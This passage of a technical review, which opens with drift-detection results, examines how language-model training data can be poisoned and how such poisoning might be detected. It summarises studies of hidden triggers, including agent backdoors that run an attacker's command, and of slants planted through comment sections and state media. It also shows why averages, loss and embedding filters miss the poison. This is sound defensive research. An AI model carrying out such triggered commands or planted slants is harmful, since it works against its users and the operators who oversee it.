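| Keystrokes | 77.5 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| Luxembourg | 90.2 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| MIRS | 66.9 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Weather | 73.0 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| Ozone | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
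| Rialto | 55.8 | 72.8 | 63.3 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Yoga | 56.8 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 62.9 | 79.0 |

With the same update schedule, the forest that retrained on all data beat the adaptive forest on eight of the 11 streams, and the forest that used only the latest batch beat it on seven. Keeping old data was often better than forgetting it. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier often matters more than whether it has a drift detector.

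The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that detectors are useless, because the ten detector pairs used weaker classifiers than the forests and the comparison did not include an ordinary forest that retrained only after a detector's alarms. The detectors look better when the methods use the same classifier. A Hoeffding tree that restarted after alarms from the decision-tree version of D3 was more accurate on eight of 11 streams than one that restarted on a fixed schedule. A tree that restarted after DDM's alarms was more accurate on seven. The fixed schedule may have been a poor one, though, since it restarted the tree every 32 to 120 examples.

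The forest cover stream is also a poor test, because repeating the previous label gave 91.4% accuracy, more than any other method achieved.

The comparison also gave every method all the labels, but a detector may be worth using if it means the operator can buy fewer labels. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* reports a small test of an ordinary random forest on forest cover records. Retraining after alarms from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector was slightly more accurate than retraining every 5,000 examples, and it used half as many labels. STUDD needed labels for only 3% of the stream, and its accuracy was between that of regular retraining and no retraining.

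### Monitoring for faults and attacks

Operators who monitor a stream to find broken sensors or poisoned records, rather than to maximize accuracy, need an alarm even if they retrain the model regularly. A model that adapts to a failing sensor may stay accurate for a while, but the sensor still needs repair. If the change comes from poisoning, routine retraining may teach the model the poisoned pattern.

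Suppose an attacker's share of the incoming training data rises steadily from 0 to 5% over 100,000 examples and then drops to zero. A model that retrains on only the latest 1,000 examples has about 5% poison in its training data at the peak, and none after another 1,000 examples. A model that retrains on all past data has 2.5% at the peak, but still has 1.25% after another 100,000 clean examples. Neither retraining approach detects the poisoning or alerts the operator to it.

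The argument about windows is also weaker for this purpose. Whether a stream has drifted has a definite answer only once someone says what to compare, for example whether this week's mail differs from a trusted sample by more than a set amount. That question has an answer even if a detector needs many examples to find it. An operator can also check some alarms by labelling messages and investigating where they came from, but these checks cannot show how many attacks passed without an alarm, so the problem of verifying missed changes remains.

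Gower-Winter and colleagues say that the current purpose of drift detection is misplaced and that detectors should help people understand where and how data changes. Their experiment is good evidence against expecting the highest accuracy from a weak classifier with a standard detector added. It included no attacks, so it cannot show whether an operator who fears poisoning should do without a monitor.

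In the ANTIDOTE study, a network detector retrained weekly on gradually poisoned data eventually missed most attacks. This gives some experimental support for monitoring because it shows the danger of retraining without an independent check, but it doesn't show that any of the detectors in these benchmarks would have caught the poisoning.

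## Detecting slow poisoning in language-model training data

Researchers built most of the detectors above for classifiers with a few classes. A language model instead reads text and predicts the next *token*, a word or part of one. Developers first *pretrain* it on a vast amount of web text, then *fine-tune* it on much smaller sets of example answers. Some also keep updating it as users rate its replies.

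### How training text arrives

Developers get web text from crawls, each a snapshot of part of the web, so a slow change would appear as a difference between successive crawls. But developers usually shuffle documents from many crawls before training, so the training batches no longer follow the order in which the data arrived. A drift detector for pretraining data would therefore have to compare the dated crawls. Repeated fine-tuning and learning from user feedback are closer to the weekly retraining of a spam filter. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies the threat that some users' feedback could change a model's responses to everyone else.

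Most comments posted on web pages never reach a language model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to text in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives 0.13%, the share of crawled pages open to poisoning through comments. This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training set, but nobody knows how much of it has been poisoned.

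### A near-constant number of documents

A *hidden trigger*, or backdoor, makes a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that planting one takes a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

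Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training sets grew with the models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by *perplexity*, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

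The behaviour was simple, though, and in the study's small tests, such triggers did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a second kind of trigger, which made a model switch from English to German.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how little they would affect an average over the whole training set. The calculation assumes that clean documents are as long as poisoned ones, that the operator knows the normal average exactly, and that every poisoned document scores 10 standard deviations above that average on some measure, a generous assumption that makes detection easier.

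| | Smallest training set | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned share | 0.007% | 0.00016% |
| Documents | 3.6 million | 155 million |
| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | 0.0007 | 0.000016 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.0005 | 0.00008 |
| Shift in standard errors | 1.3 | 0.2 |

If m poisoned documents among N each score k standard deviations too high, the mean score shifts by mk/√N standard errors. More data therefore makes the poison easier to detect when the poisoned share is fixed, because m grows with N, but harder when the number of poisoned documents is fixed. For the mean to shift by 3 standard errors, each poisoned document would have to score 23 standard deviations too high in the smallest set and 149 in the largest.

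A local test could do far better, as with the small regions of the feature space earlier. In the largest set, a region that normally holds one document in a million would contain about 155 documents. If all 250 poisoned documents also fell there, the excess would be 20 standard deviations. But the operator would have to find that region, and the web contains many harmless clumps, such as copied articles and pages made from one template, that would look just as suspicious.

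### Follow-up work in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and put their models through a full course of later training on clean data. The models were agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and the trigger made them run a command chosen by the attacker. They assumed the attacker could add documents to the pretraining data but controlled nothing else.

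When poison made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts that contained an everyday trigger, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. Success rose with model size. The smallest model's rate for the everyday trigger was 13.1%.

This behaviour took far more poison than the gibberish did. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. In a run with 20 times as much poison, it worked on 0.8%, so the noise is about as large as the effect. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger can survive clean training, but not that 250 documents are enough to plant one that does.

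In *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden actions in an agent during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. Backdoors commonly took hold once there were about 1,000.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, a filter has to remove nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues. A filter would have to remove 96% of them to leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed. If it also wrongly removed 0.1% of the clean documents, that would be about 155,000 documents.

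### Why ordinary tests miss a hidden trigger

If a share t of ordinary inputs contains the trigger phrase, the trigger can raise the error rate on ordinary inputs by at most t. When only the attacker uses the phrase, t is zero. The model can answer all other inputs as before, with the same confidence. Error-rate and margin-density detectors would then show no change, and a second model trained to imitate the first on ordinary inputs would still agree with it.

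The experiments showed little sign that training on poison damaged the models' general performance. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model from Souly and colleagues scored within one percentage point of the original. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on their benchmarks when trained with poison and 58.3% when trained without it.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) offer a partial explanation in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share ε, and the clean model is at a well-defined optimum, the extra loss on clean text is generally proportional to ε². The first-order term vanishes because the slope at an optimum is zero. If corrupting 1% of the text raised perplexity by 1%, corrupting 0.007% would raise it by only 0.00005%.

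Their own training runs followed a power law with a non-integer exponent that varied with model size and training time, so the square law is only an approximation. With an exponent of 1, the rise would be 0.007%, still very hard to notice. They also studied random corruption at higher rates, without triggers.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can help detect poisoning if the auditor's prompts cover the affected topics. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) first looks for tasks on which the two models' next-token predictions diverge, then checks the answers on those tasks for biased content. It needs no access to either model's internals. Its first stage found the targeted situations in one family of attacks and the poisoned concepts in another. The method examines finished models rather than a stream of data. A trigger that depends on one exact phrase would probably be harder to find,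 because the auditor's prompts might never contain it.

### A slant spread over many documents

Poisoning that slants a model towards a government or a product poses a different problem because it changes answers to ordinary questions. Graf and colleagues added text favouring one of two rival companies to the pretraining data of small models. When this text made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model favoured that company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage points.

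Such slants already exist on a large scale. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this comparison by itself shows only a correlation. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 118 million state-media articles in web crawls and found that they made up as much as 17.8% of the data in Uyghur. A drift detector could easily miss even a share that large if it was similar in earlier crawls, because it would then be part of the reference data the detector compares new crawls against.

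A new campaign would be easier to notice. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a Russian network known as Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training data of language models.

The effect of a slant may also depend on its share of the data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that 2,000 slanted examples among 5,000 had as much effect in fine-tuning as 4,000 among 10,000. This result comes from one kind of slant in fairly small sets, but if it holds more widely, an attacker has to supply more text to slant a larger training set, and a density test gains power as the set grows.

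### Drift detection on embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar numbers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses embeddings to judge a model's responses, but the same calculation would work on documents. It averages the embeddings of trusted texts to get a centre c, then computes for each new text with embedding e

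d = 1 − cos(e, c)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. Subtracting the average distance of the trusted texts and dividing by their standard deviation gives a score, and a high score marks an outlier.

A slanted article's embedding may be no further from the centre than that of any other news article. To detect a broad slant, it is therefore better to compare the average embedding of a whole crawl with an earlier average than to look for outlying documents. Suppose slanted documents differ from the rest by half a standard deviation in a direction the operator knows, and their share rises from zero to 1%. The average moves by 0.005 standard deviations, which takes about 360,000 documents to detect at 3 standard errors. If their share rose to only 0.00016% of the text, detection would take about 14 trillion documents.

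Drift unrelated to poisoning is a bigger obstacle here than sampling noise. An election, a war or the spread of machine-written text could easily move the average of a crawl by more than 0.005 standard deviations.

Only one of the text experiments covered here detected drift in a stream, and it used conversations rather than training data. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations with LLM-Assisted Judgment* (2025) tested a detector on 400 dialogues. With a fixed reference of normal messages, it flagged 93% of the dialogues that drifted and 35% of those that did not. When the reference was a moving window from the same dialogue, the false alarm rate rose to 99%. Embeddings worked better than word counts, with a balanced score of 0.715 against 0.581 (the baseline was 0.5). But when tuned on only 40 dialogues, the detector did no better than the baseline on new ones.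 The changes tested were also abrupt, and the dialogues were far shorter than a web crawl.

The other experiments used fixed fine-tuning sets. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned responses formed tight clusters while clean ones were spread out, because the malicious outputs resembled one another. Cluster density is less useful for detection when poison looks like ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most settings detected no poison, and the best F1 score was 0.378.

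Draganov and colleagues tested four embedding-based filters on data that favoured a subject without openly mentioning it. After filtering, one model still named the favoured subject in 30% to 82% of its answers, depending on the filter and the subject. When a random tenth of the data was removed instead, the range was 36% to 78%. The test was hard for filters that look for an unusual minority, because every example in these datasets carried the slant.

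They also trained a classifier on known examples of four slants and of clean text. It identified the right group about 30% of the time, against 20% by chance. That is too weak to filter single examples, but over 1,000 examples the difference from chance would be about 8 standard errors. A test on whole batches might therefore detect a slant that no filter can remove. However, the operator would need examples of the slant beforehand, which is unrealistic.

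Questioning the finished model was more practical. A judge model flagged a problem in every test of a model whose slant needed no trigger, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the slant depended on a trigger.

### Loss and influence scores

A language model's total loss on a document is

−log p(document)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Loss is therefore a kind of density estimate, and a high value marks a text that the model finds unusual. Every document supplies its own labels, since each token is the correct answer for the text before it, so the operator can compute the loss without paying annotators. But a poisoned document also supplies its own labels, and the loss cannot show that they are harmful.

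*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested loss as a filter on a fixed set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about the same as removing half at random. The poisoned examples taught the model to refuse certain requests. The paper suggests that these refusals may not have looked unusual because the model had already learned to refuse.

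An *influence score* estimates how a training document affects a particular output. If g is the gradient of the loss on the document, g′ is the gradient on the output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, giving the document slightly more weight changes the loss on the output at a rate of

−g′ᵀ H⁻¹ g

A large negative value means the document made the output more likely. Someone who has seen a model misbehave can use these scores to look for the cause. But when the misbehavior depends on a hidden trigger, the operator usually has no example of the bad output to start from.

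*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by comparing influence scores before and after reversing the sentiment of the text, which requires no knowledge of the attack. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence scores worked well against a single trigger but much less well against several, and that comparing the model's internal representations of the examples was more reliable. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues) found standard influence scores ineffective at identifying the training records behind toxic outputs, and scored individual tokens instead. These studies also used fixed datasets, so they don't show whether a gradual rise in loss or influence would give early warning.

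### Filtering by source

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested a filter based on source records. The filter screened news articles that a model retrieved to make forecasts, not its training data. Keeping only the 2,000 most frequent publishers nearly eliminated the effect of planted articles from unknown sites. When the same articles carried the names of approved publishers, they again moved the forecasts by 21 percentage points.

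In web data, a stranger's comment on a newspaper's site also appears under the newspaper's name. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text and comparing snapshots of the same page to flag new user-submitted text. Comparing snapshots is the closest of these to drift detection on web data, but they have not tested it. Busy pages constantly gain honest comments, so the comparison would probably be more useful for choosing what to inspect than for raising an alarm.
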